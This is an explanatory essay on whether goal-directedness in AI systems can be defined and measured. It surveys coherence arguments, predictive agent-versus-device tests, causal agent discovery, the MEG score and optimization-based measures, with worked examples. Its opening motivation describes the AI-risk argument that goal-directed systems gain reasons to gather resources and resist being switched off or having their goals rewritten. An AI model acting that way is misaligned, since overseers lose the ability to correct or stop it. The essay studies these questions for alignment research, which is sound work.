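# Can goal-directedness in AI systems be defined and measured quantitatively?

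## What goal-directedness means, and why maximising a utility function does not define it

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome. Most people would say that a dog digging for a bone is goal-directed and a landslide is not, but philosophers and computer scientists have not agreed on how to define or quantify goal-directedness.

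The gap matters most in the debate about the risks of advanced AI. Many arguments in that debate concern misaligned systems, which pursue something other than what their makers intended, and these arguments depend on the system having a goal. A system will usually achieve its goal better with more resources, and worse if somebody switches it off or rewrites the goal, so almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and resist correction. Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*, an early source of this reasoning, includes having goals in its definition of an artificial intelligence. The reasoning does not apply to a system that is highly capable but is not trying to do anything.

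Goal-directedness is about whether a system uses its abilities towards a given goal, so it differs from capability, which is what the system can achieve when it uses those abilities fully. A chess engine that could beat any human but resigns every game on the first move is very capable and has no goal-directedness towards winning.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Neural networks and doorbells both have policies. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred ones. The expected utility of an uncertain prospect is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an apple has utility 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. A coin toss that gives one orange on heads and three plums on tails then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so an agent that maximises expected utility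 will trade an apple for it.

Four simple systems will serve as test cases:

- A falling stone moves downward until something stops it.
- A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than a set temperature and off when it is warmer.
- A device that turns at walls rolls straight ahead until it touches a wall, then turns and rolls on.
- A mouse that seeks cheese takes a route through a maze to the cheese, and finds another when someone moves the cheese or blocks the way.

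Nearly everyone would rank the stone as the least goal-directed and the mouse as the most. A definition might reasonably place the thermostat and the wall-turning device in either order.

### The argument from coherence

The best-known candidate definition, which comes from economics, is that a system is goal-directed if it maximises expected utility. It rests on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. As *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) explains, the theorem concerns preferences among lotteries, which assign probabilities to a shared set of outcomes. If an agent's preferences obey four axioms, each outcome can be given a number, its utility, such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The axioms are completeness (for any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other), transitivity (if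 it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z), independence (mixing the same third lottery into both options in the same proportion doesn't change the preference) and continuity (no outcome is so good or so bad that other outcomes can't outweigh a small enough chance of it).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, argued in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that a machine should obey the axioms because disobeying them can lead to avoidable losses. His first premise is that an agent whose choices fit no consistent set of utilities and probabilities can fall into a *dominated strategy*, a course of action certain to leave it worse off than another it could have taken. His second is that a sufficiently capable agent will avoid such losses, or at least any that humans could spot. It follows that a sufficiently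 capable agent will look to humans like a maximiser of expected utility.

Yudkowsky supports the first premise with examples. Someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a slice of mushroom, they pay a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swap the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom. They end up with the slice they started with and one penny less. No scores for the toppings could fit these preferences, because mushroom would have to score higher than itself. Inconsistent exchange rates cause a similar loss. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then trades one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends up with one orange and only five apples. If she had valued an orange at a fixed number of apples, she would have refused at least one of these trades.

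A case adapted from the economist Maurice Allais brings in probability. Most people prefer a certain million dollars to a 90% chance of five million, yet prefer a 45% chance of five million to a 50% chance of one million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u(1m) > 0.9 × u(5m). The second requires 0.45 × u(5m) > 0.5 × u(1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u(5m) > u(1m), which contradicts the first. Yudkowsky shows how someone with these preferences could lose money. He imagines a coin toss that decides whether the gamble takes place, and a switch, initially set to safe, that selects the safe or the risky version. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move the switch to risky. If the gamble goes ahead, they pay another penny to move it back. They lose one penny if the gamble is called off and two if it goes ahead, and gain nothing from the switching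 in either case.

Yudkowsky presents these cases as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. For the mathematics, he points to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, discussed below. On the second premise, he grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but argues that if a machine much cleverer than its observers is still inconsistent somewhere, they probably will not notice.

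This conclusion concerns only how behaviour looks from outside. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the agent need not have any numbers in its head. A hospital administrator who saves as many lives as the budget allows will act as if each life had a consistent price, even if the thought of pricing lives appals him. Each of these cases also begins with an agent that wants something. Alice, for example, loses only because she would rather have more fruit than less.

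### A utility function for everything

In Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that starting point comes under attack. Shah, an AI safety researcher, asks whether somebody who knew a system's entire policy could tell if it was maximising expected utility. The answer is that it always is. Let *h* be the history so far, everything the system has observed and done, and let *a* be its next action. Define

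U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system collects 1 at every step. Any other behaviour collects less, so the system maximises U perfectly.

Suppose we divide the stone's fall into ten moments and count whatever it does at each moment as its action. We can define a utility function that gives 1 for moving as gravity moves it and 0 for anything else, such as hovering, rising or drifting to the left. The stone then scores ten out of ten, the maximum. Utility functions built the same way give the thermostat, the wall-turning device and the mouse full marks too. This is the triviality problem: any behaviour maximises some utility function if every utility function is allowed. It is a difficulty for defining goal-directedness as utility maximisation, and it makes measuring goal-directedness this way impossible because every object would get the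 maximum score.

Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. Nobody can exploit these agents, because they don't want anything that could be taken from them. A system can also be intelligent without having goals. Shah imagines a twitching robot with an internal part that predicts the future very accurately but has no influence on what the robot does. He agrees that no engineer would want to build such a machine, but that follows from engineers' purposes, not from any theorem about rational choice.

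This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Most of its axioms deal with probabilities, and an observer who watches a single deterministic course of events sees no probabilities. The only remaining requirement is that the ranking of histories be transitive, and one can always satisfy it by ranking the history that happened above all others.

Maximising a utility function still does not define goal-directedness if utility can depend only on the state of the world at each moment, and not on whole histories. Shah accepts that the theorem has stronger implications under this restriction, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences would take this form. Some human preferences do not. For example, a climber who wants to have walked to the summit will not accept a helicopter ride to the same spot. The falling stone also still counts as a utility maximiser if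 lower positions have higher utility, because utility then rises throughout the fall. And if every state has the same utility, every policy is optimal.

The history-based construction also makes the pizza trades consistent with maximising utility. A person who pays a penny and ends up with the original slice may have wanted exactly that sequence of slices. Katja Grace gives a similar example in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021). Airline travellers pay to end up back at home, but they don't feel swindled, because they wanted the trip. The twitching robot might in principle also have preferences about entire histories.

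Even so, Grace holds that coherence exerts a force, because pressure to avoid losses can change how a creature behaves, whether or not it logically determines what the creature will do. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), this force acts only on creatures whose choices might thwart their own preferences, so an entity without such preferences is not subject to it. This preserves much of Yudkowsky's argument as a prediction about agents that already want things, but it does not help determine whether a given system is such an agent.

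In his *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses a connection. The stone can be described as a maximiser, but there is no point in doing so, whereas a system that is worth modelling as a maximiser will also strike people as goal-directed. The test then becomes whether a utility function is useful for describing the system, rather than whether one fits. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is similar in that it treats a system as having beliefs and desires when that helps to predict it. This approach is promising, but it replaces the original definition, "maximises expected utility", with "is usefully described as maximising expected utility", and the difficulty is now in specifying what counts as useful.

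Other defenders of the coherence argument appeal to training. Reinforcement learning, in which a system's rewards shape its later behaviour, commonly rewards outcomes, and a system that goes round in circles earns little reward. They argue that training will therefore tend to remove the exotic preferences over histories that are possible in theory. This forecast is plausible, and Shah himself thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems. But the argument now depends on an empirical claim, that particular training methods make outcomes matter to the system. Testing that claim requires a way to recognise goal-directedness without assuming the answer.

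### Agents that avoid losses without a utility function

Shah does not dispute Yudkowsky's first premise but shows that little follows from it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies the premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He examines the theorems that writers on AI safety have cited and finds that none proves that agents that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, and the similar theorems of Leonard Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which construct sets of bets that lose whatever happens, constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

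Thornley doubts the completeness axiom. An agent offered two options must do something, but its preferences can still be incomplete, because there are two ways to prefer neither option. The first is indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot receives an eleventh. The second is what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness forbids. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose after a dollar is added to the egg.

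Suppose an agent slightly prefers A+ to A but cannot rank B against either. No utility function fits these preferences. If a lack of preference means equal utility, then B has the same utility as both A+ and A, so A+ and A must have equal utility, although the agent prefers A+.

Such an agent seems easy to exploit. Suppose it holds A+ and someone offers it B in exchange. It does not prefer A+ to B, so it may accept. If someone then offers it A for B, its preferences again permit the trade. It ends up with A when it could have kept A+, which is a certain loss by its own standards. Ruth Chang suggested a trap of this kind in 1997, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson examines it in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

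The trap works only if the agent happens to accept both trades. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A+ for B, the agent must now refuse A, because A is worse than A+, and so it keeps B. Since it had no preference between B and A, refusing does not leave it with an option it considers worse, and its preferences remain as incomplete as before.

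Thornley also shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against a preference, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose such an agent passes up X to reach a later choice between Y and Z. Suppose also that the rule bars Y because it is worse than X, leaving the agent with Z even though it prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is then also worse than X. But the agent would have foreseen this and would not have passed up X for two worse options, so the case cannot arise.

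Gustafsson gives similar money-pump arguments against violating the other axioms, but he notes that they assume completeness. Without that assumption, they lose their support too.

Shah disputed the title in the discussion under the post, and gave a small theorem to show that coherence theorems exist. If an agent can state how much it would pay to move between any two possible worlds, and no round trip ever loses it money, then its preferences cannot run in a circle. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences, which falls well short of establishing a utility function. Shah acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every pair of worlds. By the end they agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or only left an assumption unstated.

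In his reply, Yudkowsky complained that Thornley had conflated representation theorems, which turn given preferences into numbers, with coherence theorems, which attach a penalty to inconsistency. He also asked for a concrete example of something powerful that steers the future, does not look like an expected utility maximiser, and does not follow a dominated strategy. He noted that a rock also escapes the complete class theorem, so escaping it is not impressive in itself. The complaint about terminology does not affect Thornley's point about completeness, because Wald's theorem assumes completeness whether it is called a representation theorem or a coherence theorem. The request for an example is fairer. The agent with A+, A and B is a counterexample to the premise as stated, but it is only a hypothetical pattern of choices, and Thornley has not presented a powerful system that works this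 way.

The most developed reply is *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) by John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher. He once thought incomplete preferences were harmless, but changed his mind. In his example, two people must share a pizza, and each can veto any change.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they cannot rank anchovy against either, so pepperoni is A+, mushroom is A and anchovy is B. If they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, John vetoes the trade. If they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni, David vetoes it. Wentworth proposes that they sign a contract in advance. Under it, John gives up his veto on moves from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his veto on moves from anchovy to pepperoni with another.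 They set the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The contract then replaces some mushroom outcomes with pepperoni, which both prefer. Wentworth concludes that preferences with such gaps are unstable, because the system has an incentive to fill them in, and that once it has done so, a utility function describes it.

Wentworth presents the argument as a sketch and lists its weak points. It assumes that John and David share the same beliefs about what offers are coming, and that they are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. The second assumption is the bigger problem, and Thornley has criticised it. If the pair can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, they can take both trades without a contract or new preferences. If they cannot see it, they will never know what they missed, and so have no motive to change. This objection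 does not rule out a case Wentworth himself mentions, in which a far-sighted designer or a training process shapes the preferences of a short-sighted system. There may be real pressure towards completeness in that case, but its strength would depend on which trades the system is likely to meet, so it would have to be tested by experiment.

### What a better definition needs

Expected utility maximisation can therefore be too broad or too narrow to define goal-directedness, depending on what counts as an outcome. If utility can be assigned to whole histories, everything qualifies, including the stone and Thornley's agent. If it can be assigned only to a fixed list of options such as A+, A and B, the definition may exclude an agent that has wants, plans ahead and never takes a certain loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not specify the outcomes, so whoever applies it has to choose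 them, and that choice contains nearly everything people mean by a goal.

Others have since studied goal-directedness in its own right, including Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman in their *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (January 2021). The test cases suggest some requirements for a better definition. It has to restrict the goals it admits, or at least penalise complex ones, so that a utility function that merely copies out the policy counts for little. Shah hints at this when he says that he would expect an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone has managed to write down is probably simple. A measure also has to come in degrees, with the mouse scoring well above the stone. It has to take account of what a system would do in other circumstances. If every turn at a wall in a maze happens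 to lead towards the cheese, the device and the mouse follow the same path, and we can tell them apart only by moving the cheese. The measure also has to give a low score to the robot that predicts the future perfectly but twitches regardless of what it predicts.

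## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, describing a system as pursuing a goal is useful if it helps predict what the system will do. His example in *Intentional Systems* (1971) is a chess player who wants to predict a computer opponent's moves. The player could take the physical stance and apply the laws of physics to the circuits, which would work in principle but require far too much calculation. They could take the design stance, which means reading the program and assuming that the machine runs it without a fault. Or they could take the intentional stance, which means working out the best move for someone who knows the position and wants to win, and expecting the computer to make it. Against a strong program, only the intentional stance is practical. People predict animals in the same way. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at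 another, we know which way it will go without knowing anything about its brain or its training.

Dennett thinks it makes no difference to these predictions whether the computer "really" has beliefs and desires. For him, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody who is trying to predict it. Dennett (1981) adds in *True Believers* that belief is still objective, because the strategy of predicting a system from its supposed beliefs and desires either works or fails, though one can find out only by trying it. But the strategy works to some degree on almost anything. Dennett's examples include clams, thermostats and lightning, which an electrician described to him as always wanting to find the best way to ground. A measure therefore has to compare the goal-based description with an alternative, and the result depends a good deal on which alternative it uses.

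### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a mechanical rival. A device, in their sense, is a rule that turns everything the system has observed and done so far into probabilities for its next action. An agent is a goal, in the form of a utility function, together with a tendency to make mistakes. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes an action that serves the goal best, and with probability ε it takes some other action. Since the observer doesn't know which device or which agent might be at work, Orseau and colleagues average over many of each:

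M_d = Σ w_d × P(observed actions | device d)

M_g = Σ w_u × P(observed actions | agent with goal u)

The weights w are the observer's prior probabilities and add up to 1 within each mixture. If the observer starts with even odds between the two mixtures, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | observed actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted only to the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Each agent had one of the four balloons as its goal. The table gives the negative log likelihood for each mixture in nats, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed moves. A lower number means a better prediction.

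| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Turns when facing a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Reaches a balloon by a long detour | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, the agent mixture scores 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats higher than the device mixture. It therefore made the observed moves e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable, and the probability of "agent" is 940/941, or about 0.999. Circling and turning at walls favour the device by more than ten million to one. The detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but "agent" is still more probable, because that balloon is hard to reach and simple reactions do not explain how the triangle got there.

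The random walk shows a weakness of this method, which can give a high probability to a poor description. The 0.92 probability for "device" means only that it describes the walk slightly better than the alternative does. An observer who gave each of the four directions a probability of ¼ for all 100 steps would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than both mixtures.

This approach answers the triviality problem if the weights follow a simplicity prior, a probability distribution that favours hypotheses with shorter descriptions. A utility function that copies out the policy is about as long as the policy, so it has no advantage over describing the system as a device. The falling stone is classed as a device because Newton's laws give its path directly, whereas a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. The thermostat is borderline because the rule "heat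 when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues' clearest informal case of an agent is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays at a high level even without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically means listing a vast number of parameters, whereas the description "it wants to win at Go" is short.

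These results depend on the observer's prior. The experiment considered only balloons as goals, so it never tested whether a goal of avoiding walls predicted the triangle's turns at walls better than the turning rule did. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. The device mixture scored 64.49 nats and agents with one fixed goal scored 92.14, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the agent score dropped to 30.30, and the same moves looked like those of an agent.

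A larger set of hypotheses does not remove the problem. Suppose the observer admits every computable device and gives each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. One of those devices is a program that takes any goal and plans for it. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of this program to the description, so the agent description's advantage has a fixed limit, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalises computing time, which greatly weakens this limit. But this prior penalises devices, and not agents, for the time spent planning, so everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. No observation of the system could show whether that is the right amount. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability, in keeping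 with Dennett's view.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that Orseau and colleagues' method may misclassify lucky accidents as agents, since it uses only what the system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any agent could. The paper also points out that when a system makes just one choice between two options, every rule for making it is already very short, so a goal can't shorten the description.

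They instead define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm will set a different price if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price, but the rock will not grow if somebody widens the pipe.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Suppose the experimenter now puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, for long enough that the mouse can learn of the change. The odds are reversed, and a mouse that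 wants cheese will start choosing left. It would also switch if the cheese stayed mostly on the right but the experimenter made the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way.

Kenton and colleagues make this precise by separating ordinary variables, such as the mouse's direction, its position and whether it gets the cheese, from mechanism variables, which fix how each ordinary variable depends on its causes. The chance of slipping and the mouse's decision rule are both mechanisms. The experimenter changes one mechanism while holding the others fixed and checks whether the decision rule responds. Further interventions separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the chance of slipping, so position mattered only as a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure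 identifies decisions and goals correctly under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and can respond to the experimenter's changes.

The mouse passes this test, and the stone and the wall-turning device fail it. The thermostat does not count as an agent on its own, because if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. But the thermostat together with its design process does count as one, because designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen will generally fail, while the training process passes. Kenton and colleagues see this as an insight into where simple systems get their goal-directedness. It is less helpful for assessing the finished system, which may pursue its goal very competently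 in the conditions it was trained for.

The test also gives only a yes or a no, and the answer depends on how the modeller sets up the variables. If the model leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises the more basic objection that the theory doesn't settle which variables are mechanisms. A modeller can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse and its cheese with some variables marked as mechanisms or with none, and the procedure finds an agent only in the first version.

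### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues return to prediction, but they compare the goal with random choice. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better a goal predicts a policy than a uniform guess among the available actions does.

A goal by itself doesn't predict any particular behaviour, because a system might pursue it well or badly. So for every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it ("maximum entropy" means as random as the constraints allow). This gives a family of predictions, each of which assumes nothing about the system beyond its level of success. The score uses whichever member of the family predicts the actual policy best:

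MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the actual policy, π* ranges over the family of policies for the utility function U, D ranges over the system's decisions, and n_D is the number of options at each decision. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π. When there is only one decision, each policy in the family picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random. The policy almost always picks the best action when β is large and positive, and the worst when β is large and negative.

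Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The best predictor in the family assigns probability 0.8 to the mouse going towards the cheese, which requires e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, so β = ln 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a uniform guess. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would be perfectly predictable from its goal and would score 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two options.

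MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties:

- Multiplying the utility function by any number other than zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. This is desirable because the units of utility are arbitrary. In a simpler method that fixed β at 1, a mouse would look more goal-directed if getting the cheese had utility 2 and missing it −2.
- The score lies between 0, which a uniformly random policy gets, and the sum of log n_D over all decisions, which a policy gets if it is the only optimal one. The ceiling rises with the number of decisions, so a long task can yield a higher score than a short one simply because it offers more evidence.
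- A system scores 0 for any utility function that its actions cannot affect.

Because the multiplier may be negative, a mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a performance is to be accidental, and that consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent success. They mention that the score could be made negative for any policy that does worse than chance, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

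The goal is often unknown, in which case MEG takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. The triviality problem would return if the class included functions of the system's own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues let the user restrict the class to functions of other variables, such as the system's location.

They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without touching the cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes pushes it an extra square upward. They enlarged the goal region from one square to four and scored an optimal policy at each size. For the unknown-utility version, they trained a small neural network to find the utility function over locations that best predicted the policy.

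| Squares in goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal region grows, the known-utility score roughly halves, although it rises slightly at the last step. More policies reach a bigger target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it. The unknown-utility score hardly changes because the optimal policy still heads for the nearest part of the goal region. A utility function that rewards only those squares fits the policy just as well and is harder to satisfy by accident, so it scores higher. The first row also shows that the method is imprecise. If the network can represent the true reward, a perfect search would never score below the known-utility figure, but the actual search can get stuck, so it guarantees only a lower bound.

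Mistakes reduce the score sharply. A policy that acted at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4 for the known reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the network found. When half the actions were random, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9. Since MEG depends only on the policy, it can't show whether a low score reflects limited ability or weak pursuit of the goal.

For the test cases, MEG's most important limitation is that the score depends on the modeller's choice of variables. If the modeller counts hovering and rising among the falling stone's options and gives lower positions higher utility, falling is the only optimal policy and the stone gets the maximum score. If the modeller counts falling as the only option, the maximum possible score is log 1 = 0, so the stone scores zero. MEG takes this choice as given, whereas Orseau and colleagues at least compare Newton's laws with the stone's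 supposed desire as explanations of the fall.

MacDermott and colleagues also warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us very little, because any deterministic policy scores the maximum relative to its own actions if the class of utility functions is broad enough. Conversely, a system that is strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure may get a low score. They recommend treating MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and not concluding from a low score that a system has no goals.

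The score also depends on the situations the system meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. The wall-turning device will score as well as the mouse in any maze where its turns happen to lead to the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring a system under deliberate changes to its environment, as in Kenton and colleagues' test, might separate its true goals from goals that merely fit its behaviour, but they leave this to future work. The calculation may also be intractable in a large environment, because it requires running many different policies there. The CliffWorld experiments ran on a laptop, but their environment had only 40 squares.

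Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is simpler to compute. They count a policy as goal-directed if it is near-optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few places. They train a classifier to tell policies optimised for randomly chosen sparse rewards from policies chosen at random. If the classifier gives a policy probability *p* of being one of the optimised ones, the policy's score is p/(1 − p). In small artificial environments, policies with high scores tended to keep many states within reach and avoid standing still, as one would hope. In a simulated taxi game, the results were inconclusive. Xu and Rivera scrambled 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but their classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. They also trained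 a classifier on the internal activations of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, and it could distinguish versions fine-tuned on one random token per text from versions fine-tuned on every token. This is evidence that the density of the training signal detectably affects the model's activations, but not that either version has a goal.

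## Measuring how far a system steers outcomes

Under other proposals, a system is goal-directed to the extent that it brings the world into some particular condition. The idea goes back at least to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the system reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. They were most interested in negative feedback, where the system detects how far it is from the final condition and acts to close the gap. A torpedo that homes in on a ship works this way, but a clock does not, because its hands have no final position to reach.

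A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom when someone pushes it, but few people would say it has a purpose. Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), and Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), proposed stricter definitions of goal-directedness that exclude such cases. Sommerhoff required that a system's responses could in principle vary independently of its circumstances, yet match them across a range of circumstances so that the same result follows. Nagel required a similar independence among the parts of the system. One of his examples is body temperature. Blood vessels in the skin widen when the body is too hot and muscles shiver when it is too cold, and these processes compensate for the weather only because the body is organised in a particular way. The marble doesn't meet these requirements because its displacement alone determines the force that brings it back.

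Accounts that define goals by results also have trouble when the goal is missing or impossible. A cat may wait for hours at an empty mousehole, but under the 1943 definition its waiting has no purpose because there is no mouse to reach. Sommerhoff's and Nagel's versions handle this case better because they depend on what would happen in other circumstances, and the cat would pounce if a mouse came out. They still have trouble with someone who spends years trying to build a perpetual motion machine, because that person would not succeed in any circumstances.

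### Target sets and basins of attraction

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) restates the older idea in the language of dynamical systems. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it. The definition applies to the whole physical system, so it doesn't require identifying which part does the optimizing. For example, a sealed chamber containing builders, food, timber and a blueprint is an optimizing system. Its targets are the arrangements that include a finished house, and if someone knocks down a wall, the builders put it up again. Moving billiard balls have no such tendency. If someone shifts one of them a few inches, they are likely to come to rest in quite different places.

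Flint's computational example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with the guess x = 1 and repeatedly moves x a little way down the slope of (x² − 2)². Overwriting a variable mid-run would ruin most programs, but if someone overwrites x here, the next few steps correct it. The size of the basin of attraction takes some work to determine, even for a program of a few lines. Flint includes every number the computer can store, which is too many. From −1 the program settles on −√2, and from 100, with Flint's step size, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

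Flint suggests grading these systems by robustness, meaning along how many dimensions, and by how much, they can be disturbed and still reach their target. A ball rolling in a valley still reaches the bottom if its position or speed changes, but not if a barrier blocks the slope. If a robot is there to get the ball to the bottom, the ball reaches it despite the barrier. Flint also asks whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target. Changing a few memory registers could make the robot take the ball somewhere else, but no such change would redirect a ball rolling on its own.

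Robustness gives odd results on the test cases. The mouse in its maze does well, as does a thermostat together with its heater and room, which recovers after someone opens a window. The wall-turning device fails because it doesn't head toward any particular state. But the falling stone passes, because it ends up on the ground from a wide range of starting points. Flint accepts that a ball in a valley optimizes weakly, and treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems. A tree, for instance, is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent. *Defining optimization* adds that most people are interested in optimization because it is surprising or impressive, and a simple attractor is neither. Robustness is also hard to score, because the number of dimensions depends on how finely one describes the system.

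### Optimization power

An earlier proposal does give a number. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a preference ordering over outcomes and asks how small a target the system has hit:

optimization power = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as the actual one / number of possible outcomes)

Suppose a toy robot takes ten steps along a corridor, each left or right, and its charger is ten squares to the right. Only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of steps reaches the charger, so a robot that gets there scores −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits. If finishing nearer to the charger is better, a robot that steps left once and right nine times scores about 6.5 bits, because 11 of the 1,024 sequences do at least as well. These scores depend on what we count as an outcome. The robot can finish on only 11 different squares, so if we count squares instead of sequences,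 reaching the charger scores log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits.

A robot that chose its steps by tossing a coin would also score 10 bits on the rare run that reached the charger. To remove the effect of luck, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) averages an action's score over all the outcomes it might lead to. If reaching the charger is all that matters, a failed run scores 0, since every outcome is at least as good as failure. The coin-tossing robot then averages 10/1,024, or about 0.01 bits, while a robot that always reaches the charger still averages 10.

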